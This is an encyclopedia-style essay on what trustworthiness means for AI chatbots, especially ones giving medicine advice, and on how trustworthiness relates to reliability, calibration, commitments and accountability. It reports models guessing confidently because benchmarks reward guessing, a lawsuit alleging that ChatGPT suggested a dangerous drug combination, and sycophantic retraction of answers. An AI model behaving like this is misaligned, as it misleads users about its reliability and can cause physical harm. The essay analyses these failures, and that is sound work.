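# What trustworthiness means for AI systems, and whether it can be defined without accountability

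## What trust, trustworthiness and accountability mean

Trustworthiness is whatever in a person, system or institution makes it fitting to trust them. Philosophers have written about it mostly with people in mind. Researchers in computing, law and ethics now also apply the word to artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about what it requires, including whether a source of information can be trustworthy without accountability, that is, if nobody has to answer for what it tells people.

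Someone who already takes one medicine might ask a chatbot whether she can safely take a second with it, and do so because it says yes. If the answer is right, she has got what a pharmacist would have told her, but if it is wrong, she may come to serious harm. A pharmacist who gave the same wrong advice might have to explain it to a professional tribunal or a court and could lose the right to practise, whereas the chatbot has no licence to lose. That difference may bear on whether the chatbot deserved her trust in the first place, or only on what happens afterwards.

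The case is common. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 American adults for the Pew Research Center and found that 34 percent use chatbots for health in some way, and 22 percent for information about treatments. In a Harris Poll that also counted voice assistants such as Siri, 26 percent of adults had asked an AI tool about side effects or dosage, according to Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026). Among people who had used AI for advice on physical health, 58 percent checked the answer with a professional, according to a TribLive report on a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF.

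### Reliance and trust

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will perform as expected. People rely on chairs, the weather and each other. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* notes, but they disagree about what else it involves.

Much of the later debate starts from the contrast Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) between trusting people and counting on their habits. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on any good will towards them. According to the philosopher Zac Cogley, feeling betrayed, unlike feeling disappointed, means feeling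 that someone has violated an important relationship.

People can keep relying on someone after they stop trusting them. Baier imagines shoppers who still buy from the local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves. They may have no choice, and they may count on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep him careful. That concern would serve them equally well if he cared nothing for them. Someone who uses a chatbot because they are sure its maker fears bad publicity is relying on the same kind of motive.

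Survey answers do not separate trust from reliance. Of the people in the Harris Poll who used AI for medical information, 88 percent said they trusted it (14 percent completely) and 90 percent said they took steps to check it. Some checking is compatible with trust, since a patient can trust her doctor and still read the leaflet. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that, past some threshold, the more we monitor someone, the less we trust them. Much of what the respondents called trust may have been reliance combined with checking.

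Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a chatbot in Baier's sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", and who counted firms and government bodies among the things with wills. The same entry describes a more permissive view from Paul Faulkner, who recognises both "predictive" trust, which is reliance plus the belief that the other will come through, and "affective" trust, which includes the expectation that the other *ought* to come through and will do so for that reason. Only affective trust can be betrayed. Below, *trust* means affective trust unless an author uses the word in a weaker sense.

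### Trustworthiness, for whom and in what

Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, so either can occur without the other. The woman with the two medicines may trust a chatbot because it writes fluently, though fluency is no sign that its answers about drugs are right. She may also have excellent evidence for trusting a chatbot that turns out to be untrustworthy. Philosophers would call her trust justified, because the evidence supported it, but not well-grounded, because the chatbot was not trustworthy.

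Trustworthiness is usually limited to particular people and a particular domain. Baier treated trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another with some particular thing. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple oversteps what he was trusted with, and so acts in an untrustworthy way *as a babysitter*, however kindly he means it. Jones similarly holds that a person is trustworthy with respect to somebody, in some domain. An AI system might give sound answers about common painkillers to healthy adults and poor ones about a child with kidney disease, so we can't say whether it is trustworthy without specifying for whom and in what domain. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) argues that the requirements for trustworthiness also depend on context, because not every AI system needs the same degree of accuracy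 or fairness.

How much trustworthiness requires depends on what trust is. Jones defends this principle in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* before giving her own account, in which trustworthy people are competent and respond to the fact that someone is counting on them. She argues that trust is the fitting response to what is trustworthy, as fear is to what is dangerous, so a theory of trust has to match a theory of trustworthiness. If trust is only a high estimate of the chance that someone will do a thing, then anyone with enough motive to do it is trustworthy, whatever the motive. If trust includes belief in the other person's integrity, trustworthiness has to include integrity. On this principle, it can still be sensible to trust someone untrustworthy, as when a parent trusts an unreliable teenager with the car in the hope of making him more reliable.

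Arguments about AI can easily break this rule. A critic might say that users trust chatbots, meaning that they expect correct answers, and then say that this trust is misplaced because chatbots have no good will. This pairs a thin notion of trust with a thick notion of trustworthiness. If users expect only correct answers, then correct answers are enough to make their trust appropriate. The critic would need to show that users expect more, and a poll in which people say they "trust" the information is not enough to show that.

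### Accountability

Mark Bovens wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough for scholars to tell whether a given European institution was accountable at all, since in everyday politics calling an official accountable is often just praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defined it as a relation between an *actor* and a *forum*, the person or body to which the actor owes an account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a disciplinary tribunal. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the term *answerability* for the step in which the actor meets its obligation to give reasons.

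The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and need not follow in any particular case, but they must be possible. Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would settle for reporting, justification and debate, but he sides with those who require more, because without possible consequences the actor is merely providing information. Definitions written for AI sometimes omit this element. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist, who defines accountability as the need to explain and justify one's decisions to partners, users and others. In the medicines case, a user who asks a chatbot why it called the combination safe will usually get reasons, and if she objects she may get an apology. That exchange might count as accountability under a definition that requires only explanation, but it does not under Bovens's, because the program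 has no obligation to her and cannot face consequences.

Several neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability:

- *Responsibility* is being in charge of something, or being the one to whom an outcome is attributable. A company can take responsibility for its model while nobody is in a position to question the company. The words are close relatives all the same: Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, points out that Dutch has a separate noun for each, *verantwoordelijkheid* and *verantwoording*, and that both come from the verb for answering.
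- *Liability* is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm. It is one of the consequences an actor may face, but a company can also pay a settlement and explain nothing.
- *Transparency* is openness to view. Bovens treats it as a prerequisite of accountability and no more than that, because published information does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it.
- *Control* is power over conduct, and it includes orders and incentives given in advance. A company that retrains a model after a bad answer is controlling it, not calling it to account.

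The element of consequences is in tension with Baier's view of trust. In *Trust*, her 1991 Tanner Lectures, Baier described trust as an alternative to vigilance and to reliance on the threat of sanctions. She argued that if someone does what we trust them to do only because they fear the consequences of being caught, we have reason enough to stop trusting them, though we may go on relying on them. Trustworthiness is what makes trust fitting, and it would be odd if exposure to sanctions were what made it so. This is not a contradiction, however, because Baier also wrote that to trust is to "delay the accounting for a while", which leaves room for an accounting later. A person can also be subject to sanctions without acting from fear of them, as is presumably true of most good pharmacists.

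### What a language model is, and what one trusts

Large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, use machine learning to produce natural language (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026, *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*). A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well how a passage continues. The resulting model writes fluently and reproduces much that is true, but only because true statements are common in the text. People or other models then compare candidate answers, and the developer uses this feedback to train the model to give the preferred kind more often. Before a conversation begins, the company running the service adds written instructions on matters such as tone and forbidden topics. It also builds a product around the model, with a chat window and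 perhaps web search, a memory of earlier conversations, filters and warnings. The answer also depends on what the user types, and Ryan and colleagues explored how a model might help a patient add the facts needed for a safe answer.

The provider, the company that trains and supplies the model, can change any of these layers later without renaming the product. A May 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, shows why such changes matter. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, allege that ChatGPT suggested he take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. He died after combining the two with alcohol, according to the complaint as reported in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). The parents also say that ChatGPT at first refused his questions about drugs, but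 that this changed when OpenAI launched the model GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version no longer available. It had retired GPT-4o in February 2026, as Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports.

"Trusting ChatGPT" can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean trusting *one answer*, which may be correct even if the system is often wrong. It can mean trusting *the model* to perform well generally on a given kind of question, and evidence of this is out of date once the provider replaces the model. Or it can mean trusting *the provider* to test its product, warn of its limits and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. When another organisation (the deployer) uses the model, such as a pharmacy chain in its app, the user may be trusting that organisation too.

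These concepts are easy to confuse. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes a remark blaming the program: "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today." But the suit is against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Scholars are divided in a similar way. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found that the concept is contested, with some papers treating trustworthiness as a property of the individual system and others placing it in the institutions around the system.

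### Part, cause or evidence

Nearly everyone who writes about trustworthy AI mentions accountability, but they connect the two in different ways.

Accountability might be part of trustworthiness. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) adopts a list of six dimensions of trustworthy AI from an earlier survey. One of them is accountability, meaning that a third party can assess the system and assign responsibility for its failures. But a list like this is weak evidence about the concept. This one reads more like a specification for a good product than an analysis of what makes trust appropriate. It also includes environmental sustainability, which is good in a chatbot but hardly a reason to believe what it tells you about two medicines.

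Accountability might instead be a *cause* of trustworthiness. Bovens notes that many actors anticipate a forum's bad verdict and adjust their policies beforehand. A provider that expects to defend its drug advice in court has a reason to test that advice before release. This effect is not guaranteed. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that some forms of audit damage the professional work they are meant to improve.

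Accountability might also supply evidence. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls auditability the "evidentiary backbone of trustworthiness", because claims about a system's safety are hard to verify unless somebody can reconstruct what it did. That reason concerns verification, and a system can be safe even if nobody can show that it is. People who call such a system untrustworthy may only mean that they cannot tell whether it is safe.

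*Designing for Accountable Agents* summarises Michael Winikoff's three prerequisites for people to trust autonomous systems: a social framework for recourse, an explanation when a decision harms the user, and checks that the system has the properties it should. Explanations and checks provide evidence about whether the system is trustworthy. A right to recourse, such as compensation, reduces what the user stands to lose, so it can make relying on a system reasonable even if the system is not especially trustworthy.

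To distinguish the three relations, suppose that two chatbots give the same answers to every question about medicines, and that their makers have so far taken the same care, but courts and regulators can hold only one maker to account. If accountability is a cause of trustworthiness, the other maker's chatbot may well get worse over time, but the two are equally trustworthy today. If accountability is evidence of trustworthiness, users have less of it for that chatbot, though it is just as trustworthy. If accountability is part of trustworthiness, that chatbot is already less trustworthy, and no definition of trustworthiness can leave accountability out. If accountability is only a cause, or evidence, or both, a definition can omit it, even if in practice hardly any provider would become trustworthy, or be able to prove it, without being accountable to someone.

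## Trustworthiness as reliability

On the simplest account, a trustworthy source is one that is likely enough to be right. The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a well-known version in 1988. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* quotes his definition of trust as "a certain level of subjective probability" that someone will perform a particular action. The truster makes this estimate before she can monitor the action, and the action affects what she does herself. Gambetta thought that when we call someone trustworthy, we imply that they are likely enough to benefit us, or at least not harm us, for us to consider cooperating with them.

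The definition doesn't say whose estimate of the probability counts or how high the probability must be. A usable version has to mean the actual chance of a good outcome, because if it meant the truster's own estimate, she could never trust someone untrustworthy. How high that chance must be depends on the stakes, so the same chatbot can be trustworthy about cough sweets but not about blood thinners. Suppose a right answer about her two medicines is worth 1 to the woman from the earlier example, because it saves her a call to the pharmacist, and a wrong answer harms her by L. If p is the chance that the answer is right, acting on it benefits her on average only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If a mistake is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, p must be more than 90 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, p must be more than 99 percent.

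On this account, the reasons for good performance don't matter. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, imagines a slapdash tax adviser who does good work because his boss regularly audits it. Pritchard thinks the adviser's clients can rely on him without trusting him. By Gambetta's standard the adviser is trustworthy, and accountability to his boss makes him so. But the audits only cause his trustworthiness, and he would be just as trustworthy if he worked as carefully out of habit, with nobody checking.

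### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán calls his reliability account of algorithms computational reliabilism. It draws on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives people *defeasible* reasons to act on outputs, meaning reasons that further evidence can defeat. For example, a chatbot's good record is no longer enough reason to follow its advice about a medicine if the medicine's leaflet contradicts it.

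The main alternative is transparency, the idea that we should believe an output once we can see how the algorithm reached it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, argue that this leads to a regress. Researchers often explain an opaque model by building a second, simpler model of how it works. They then need a reason to think the second model accurately represents the first, and if they built a third model to check, they would need a reason to trust that one too. At some point they have to accept a model as reliable on other grounds, and computational reliabilism is an account of those grounds.

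Durán sorts *reliability indicators* into three types. The first concerns technical performance, such as error rates, data handling and testing on unfamiliar cases. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses, did badly by these measures. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to stop a software fault from hurting anyone. The second type concerns how well the system fits with established science. The third is social, and covers debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by other people.

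Scientific fit matters because a high score can mislead. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. They then retrained it with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that overfitting alone did not explain the original result. Durán still counts the network as unreliable, because criminality is a social and legal category and no accepted science connects it to facial features such as the curve of the mouth.

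This verdict fits poorly with his definition. A network that sorted people correctly most of the time, wherever it was used, would meet the definition even without scientific support. The better argument is that without a scientific reason for the pattern, nobody should expect it to hold for other photos, and Durán himself doubts that it would. He also holds that reliability is a *propensity* to get things right, not just a track record. On that view, the network's score is evidence about how it will perform, but so is the lack of a supporting theory, which counts against its reliability.

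The same reasoning shows how accountability fits into this view. Durán and Pozzi describe how researchers using BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team advised caution for those patients. Regulators then apply their own tests to any new drug. In such exchanges, the people who put forward an AI system's result have to defend it to others who can reject it. It makes more sense to count this scrutiny as evidence of reliability, and sometimes a cause, than as part of reliability itself, because scrutiny can also reveal that a system is bad. Durán's statement that indicators of this kind "confer" reliability may suggest otherwise.

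Durán and Pozzi treat reliability as only part of trustworthiness, because they think trust also needs an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment. But even for someone who only wants the right answer about two medicines, being right "most of the time" is far too low a standard, since a system could meet it and still get 49 questions in 100 wrong. The account also needs Gambetta's "high enough" requirement and must specify which questions to count.

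### Reliable on which questions?

Durán and Pozzi raise a worry about rare failures. If a system that usually agrees with cancer specialists tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy, it still counts as reliable overall, but it is unclear whether his doctors are entitled to keep relying on it.

If a system misses a patient's cancer, whether his doctors should trust it less depends on the kind of mistake. If the system's errors are random, one more gives them little reason to do so. If it misses this cancer in most patients like him, it was never reliable for those patients, however good its overall record.

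Suppose that a chatbot answers 1,000 test questions about medicines, with these results:

| Type of question | Asked | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Rare | 100 | 69 | 69% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

The provider can truthfully advertise 96 percent accuracy, but the chatbot answers only 69 percent of rare questions correctly. Someone who asks a rare question is therefore almost eight times as likely to get a wrong answer as the advertised figure suggests. That figure also depends on the mix of questions in the test. If three in ten had been rare, the same chatbot would have scored 90 percent.

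Statisticians call the set of cases over which one counts successes the *reference class*. Every question belongs to many reference classes. Hers is a question about medicines, about a rare combination, and perhaps about a rare combination in a woman over 70 with weak kidneys. Narrower classes are more relevant to her, but they contain fewer test questions. With 69 right answers out of 100, the chatbot's true rate on rare questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 78 percent. If the narrowest of these classes had ten test questions and the chatbot got seven right, the range would be about 35 to 93 percent. In the extreme case, the class contains only her question, which the chatbot will get right or wrong, so there is no rate to measure.

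Durán adopts the philosopher William Alston's definition, under which a reliable instrument usually gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases". This does not solve the problem, because it is difficult to say which range is appropriate. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though he notes that many of the claims made for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. Agreement with doctors is an imperfect test of being right, but a hospital in Seoul would still have been unwise to rely on the American results.

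A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class that has enough data and that the person relying on the answer can tell she belongs to. The second condition is hard to meet because the woman with the two medicines may not know that her combination is rare, and she can't tell from a fluent answer whether her question is rare or common.

### Calibration

A warning from the chatbot would help her. A source is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Suppose the chatbot gave 99 percent confidence for its answers on common combinations and 69 percent for those on rare ones. She could then see that she should check her answer, even if she didn't know why it was doubtful. By the earlier formula, acting on an answer with 69 percent confidence makes sense only if a mistake would harm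 her no more than about 2.2 times as much as a right answer would help her.

Calibration is not enough by itself. A chatbot that attached 96 percent to every answer would be perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 questions, but it wouldn't help her tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. She needs confidence levels that also make that distinction. The reference-class problem therefore returns, because she still has to ask which answers the chatbot is calibrated on. But she is better off than before, because the chatbot now does some of the sorting she could not do herself.

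Current models' stated confidence is an imperfect guide to their reliability. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) reviews studies in which this confidence predicts whether factual answers are correct, sometimes better than the models' token probabilities do. These studies also find that models are often overconfident, and that the quality of their estimates varies with the model, the task and how they are asked. A model may also express high confidence in a recommendation and then reverse it when asked the same question again.

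### Why models guess

Overconfidence partly reflects how developers train and test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on a hard exam when they do not know the answer. This guessing produces plausible falsehoods called *hallucinations*. The same authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, developed the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

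In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how text continues. Suppose the training text contains no errors but never mentions a certain person's birthday. A model that has learned well will still complete "was born on" with a date, because a date normally follows those words, but nothing in the text indicates which of the 365 dates is correct.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" relates producing true statements to recognising them. One can use a language model to sort a collection of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model sorts badly, it gives too much probability to errors or too little to truths, so it will tend to produce errors when it writes. The paper proves that the model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes,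 if its probabilities are reasonably well calibrated and there are many more possible errors than truths, as there are for a person's birthday.

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate for these facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear often. This is a reason to expect a gap like the one between common and rare questions in the medicines example. However, the result applies to a model that has only finished this first stage of training, before the developer trains it further or connects it to a search engine.

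Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are therefore avoidable, even though no model will ever answer every question correctly. But most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only help. If the model is 30 percent sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing earns an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and the model does better to abstain. With that penalty, answering is better than abstaining only above 75 percent confidence, which is the threshold given by the woman's rule L/(1 + L) when L is 3.

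The medicines test shows how this could work against her. A more cautious version of the chatbot might answer all the common questions as before but only 40 of the rare ones, getting 36 of those right and telling the other 60 users to ask a pharmacist. Its wrong answers would fall from 40 to 13. Its score on an ordinary test would also fall, from 960 to 927, so it would drop down the rankings and its developer would have a reason not to release it. If the test deducted 3 points for each error, the cautious version would score higher, with 888 points to the original's 840.

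### How often current models are wrong

Kalai and colleagues found this conflict on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's model o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

They then ran an experiment on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce hallucinations, they had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged that the two answers conflicted. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared about rankings would have left it out. The researchers then told the models how they would be scored, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error. The models abstained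 more often as the penalty rose, and the method now improved their scores at every penalty.

Without it, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to answer nothing. They adjusted to the stakes, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that more than a quarter of the answers a model chose to give were wrong, even though answering was worthwhile only above 75 percent confidence. With a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong, even though answering required at least 90 percent confidence.

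The figures come from questions about obscure trivia, so they don't give the error rate for questions about medicines. The researchers also ran each model at its default settings, so the experiment is a poor guide to which of the four is best. But it is directly relevant to calibration, because it shows that a user who tells a chatbot to answer only if it is 90 percent sure cannot assume that 90 percent of its answers will be right.

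Rare facts are also hard for outsiders to check. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on details of his own life, where he could recognise almost any error. Few users know their subject that well. The woman is asking about her medicines because she does not know the answer, and if the combination is unusual, few people may know it.

### Whether reliability explains anything

Jones raises a more basic objection in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*. She thinks a concept should help us explain things or decide what to encourage. On Gambetta's account, any motive will do, from fear to virtue, so trustworthy people have nothing in common except that they are likely to do the job, and calling them trustworthy doesn't explain why they do it. There could also be no general theory of how to make people more trustworthy, since what strengthens fear may do nothing for virtue. The account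 also leaves out the person who trusts, because it makes trustworthiness a relation between an agent and an action, and the agent may have no concern with her at all.

Jones goes too far in calling such a concept useless, since we often group things by their effects. Arsenic and carbon monoxide poison people in different ways, but the word "poisonous" is still useful. Likewise, someone choosing between two chatbots wants to know which one gives right answers about medicines, and can use that information without knowing how either works.

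Her objection has more force when circumstances change. Suppose two chatbots are both right about 99 percent of common drug combinations. One looks up each pair of drugs in a database that pharmacists keep up to date, while the other relies on what it learned from its training text. When a new drug comes on the market, the first will probably remain as accurate, but the second probably won't. No one could predict this from their scores alone. Computational reliabilism can account for the difference, because its indicators include how a system gets its results. But then the explanation comes from the indicators, and the overall success rate is something they explain. Jones's objection therefore succeeds against an account based on probability alone, but has much less force against Durán's version.

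A reliabilist can also take some account of the truster by asking how reliable the chatbot is on questions like hers. This treats her as a member of a reference class, but it doesn't mean the chatbot is responding to her. For Jones, we need a separate concept of trustworthiness to describe that response, since the word "reliable" already covers everything else. A reliabilist could accept Jones's use of "trustworthy" and still maintain that reliability is what to look for in a source of drug information.

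### Often right but easily wrong

Pritchard grants that generative AI is reliable, in the sense that its answers are very likely to be accurate, but argues that it is still untrustworthy. In his view, it is appropriate to rely on something only if the outcome is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have failed to occur. He gives the example of a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw, so nobody should trust it despite its high success rate.

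He thinks knowledge requires safety too. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't *know* it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because such papers take great care over lottery results and could not easily have printed the wrong one.

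Pritchard then argues that the answers of generative AI are unsafe. He points out that these systems invent facts and even sources, and that a change to an image too small for a person to see can turn an accurate description into a wildly wrong one. When a user objects to an invention, the system usually withdraws it at once, which Pritchard takes to show that the system was neither making an honest mistake nor trying to deceive. He uses Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference" to describe a system that gives true answers by default, because it has learned to imitate experts, but has no concern for truth and so can easily give false ones. He concludes that people can't gain knowledge by trusting generative AI, though they can still learn from it if they check what it tells them. He allows that future systems may be safe.

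The parachute example is less convincing than it looks, because a 1 percent chance of death is reason enough to refuse to jump, whether or not the parachute nearly fails the other 99 times. The jumper would run the same risk with a parachute picked at random from a hundred, of which 99 are sturdy and one is a hidden dud, and it is hard to see why she should prefer that. Pritchard notes that parachutes come with a reserve, which he attributes to safety rather than to any unreliability in the main chute. But a reserve also improves the odds. If each chute opens 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, both will fail only once in 10,000 jumps.

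Pritchard's lottery example is stronger. Someone who believes her ticket has lost, going only on the odds, has better odds of being right than any chatbot can offer, yet we hesitate to say that she knows it. This is a good reason to think that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false, but a weaker reason to think that sensible reliance does, since she would be right to plan her spending as if the ticket had lost. Pritchard replies that you would be appalled if somebody tore up your ticket because of the odds alone. But keeping a ticket until the result is out takes no effort, which is enough to explain that reaction.

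How easily a chatbot is wrong depends on which of its answers are counted, which is the reference-class problem again. Believing everything a chatbot tells you is probably unsafe, but believing what it tells you about the capital of France probably isn't, and the same may be true of two very common painkillers. Pritchard could answer that the errors turn up in surprising places, so users cannot tell which answers are safe to believe. That is true for many users today, though better calibration would reduce the problem. His evidence of indifference can also be read differently, because a model may withdraw an answer out of sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the user, and would then withdraw true answers too. And if a model's stated confidence predicts whether it is right, as in some of the studies Vardi and Sedoc review, the model is not wholly insensitive to the difference between true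 and false answers.

Pritchard is also arguing against a narrower view than Durán's. He treats reliability as purely a matter of frequency, and mentions with scepticism some philosophers' view that a richer kind of reliability can guarantee safety. Durán's propensity could be this richer kind. An engineer who examined the flawed parachute would count the flaw against it, whatever its record.

Vardi and Sedoc turn the idea behind safety into a test of a single recommendation. They ask a model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reword it or list the options in a different order. If the choice changes, it has no support. They then add details that make the situation more specific, and finally try broader or related situations. A choice that changes only when they add details has conditional support, and one that never changes has strong support. In the medicines case, the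 woman might ask which of two painkillers to take with her usual tablets. She should ignore the answer if it depends on which painkiller she names first. If it changes when she mentions kidney disease, she knows to ask the pharmacist about that.

Across 100 such choices, independent people tended to agree more with one another when the model's recommendation had stronger support. Vardi and Sedoc found this association in all seven models they tested, and it was statistically significant in six. But people can agree and still be wrong, and a model that has thoroughly learned a mistake about two medicines could repeat it in every variation.

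## Trustworthiness as keeping commitments or performing a function

The woman with the two medicines can learn from a chatbot's success rate how likely it is to be right, but not whether a wrong answer would count as a failure on its part. To call something a failure, we need a norm, meaning a standard that it ought to meet. An umbrella that makes a poor walking stick has not failed, because nobody made it or sold it as a walking stick.

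Many philosophers have looked for the norm in good motives, which are hard to apply to AI. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) describe the problem in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. An account of trust that considers only evidence can hardly separate trustworthy AI from merely reliable AI, but if trustworthiness requires goodwill, calling a machine trustworthy may be a category mistake. Two accounts try to avoid both results by adding to reliability a norm that doesn't involve motives.

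### Commitments

The philosopher Katherine Hawley argues that commitments distinguish trust from mere reliance. In an example recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and you eat what he leaves. You rely on him but do not trust him, because he has made no commitment to feed you. Now suppose that the two of you enjoy eating together, he tells you what he plans to bring tomorrow, and you say how much you are looking forward to it. If that amounts to a commitment and he arrives with nothing, you can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology, even if your chance of getting lunch was the same in both cases.

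Hawley holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that she has a commitment to do it and relying on her to meet it. Distrusting her means believing that she has the commitment but not relying on her to meet it. Neither attitude fits when there is no commitment. For example, if a colleague has never offered you lunch, not relying on her to provide it isn't distrust.

On this view, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, explain that this requires a person to be diligent in keeping her existing commitments and careful not to make new ones she is not competent to fulfil. Her motives are irrelevant. In Pritchard's example, a tax adviser who works carefully only because his boss audits him is trustworthy as long as he does what he has committed to do for his clients.

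The demand for caution seems to favour the chatbot that sends people with rare drug combinations to a pharmacist, since it avoids commitments it cannot keep. Simion and Kelp think Hawley's view rewards caution too much. They imagine a self-driving car that never commits to driving anyone anywhere. It has no unfulfilled commitments, but they think it is less trustworthy than a car that accepts trips and sometimes fails to complete them.

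The example shows that the car is useless, which is not quite the same as untrustworthy. A friend who never makes promises does not break any either. The car seems worse than the friend because somebody sold it as a means of transport. Hawley can account for this difference. She holds that people who enter certain roles and relationships take on *meta-commitments*, commitments to make further commitments. A pharmacist who refused to answer any question about medicines would break one.

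It is harder to say how a machine could have commitments. Simion and Kelp consider the idea that they come from its design, so that a cancer-diagnosis system is committed to finding tumours because its designers meant it to find them. They object that a badly designed system can work exactly as its design specifies, and so keep its commitments, yet be less trustworthy than a normal system. In one of their examples, a design flaw leaves the system unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours. In the other, the design includes a line that makes the system crash whenever it meets such a tumour. Adding a meta-commitment, shared by all cancer-diagnosis systems, to recognise common tumours would not answer the objection. If commitments come from design plans, this one would have to come from a plan for cancer-diagnosis systems in general, and there is no such plan.

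This is a good objection to the idea that commitments come from design plans, but a commitment usually comes from what one party has led another to expect. If a company sells a hospital a system for diagnosing cancer, the hospital can expect it to find common tumours, whatever the engineers wrote in their plan. That explains what is wrong in both examples, but it means that the company made the commitment, not the system.

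### Contracts

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) adapts Hawley's idea for computer science. It treats all trust in AI as trust that the system will keep to a *contract*, which specifies the behaviour the user anticipates. It defines a model as trustworthy to a contract if the model can maintain that contract. The same model can therefore be trustworthy to one contract and not to another, so people who discuss trust in AI should say which contract they mean.

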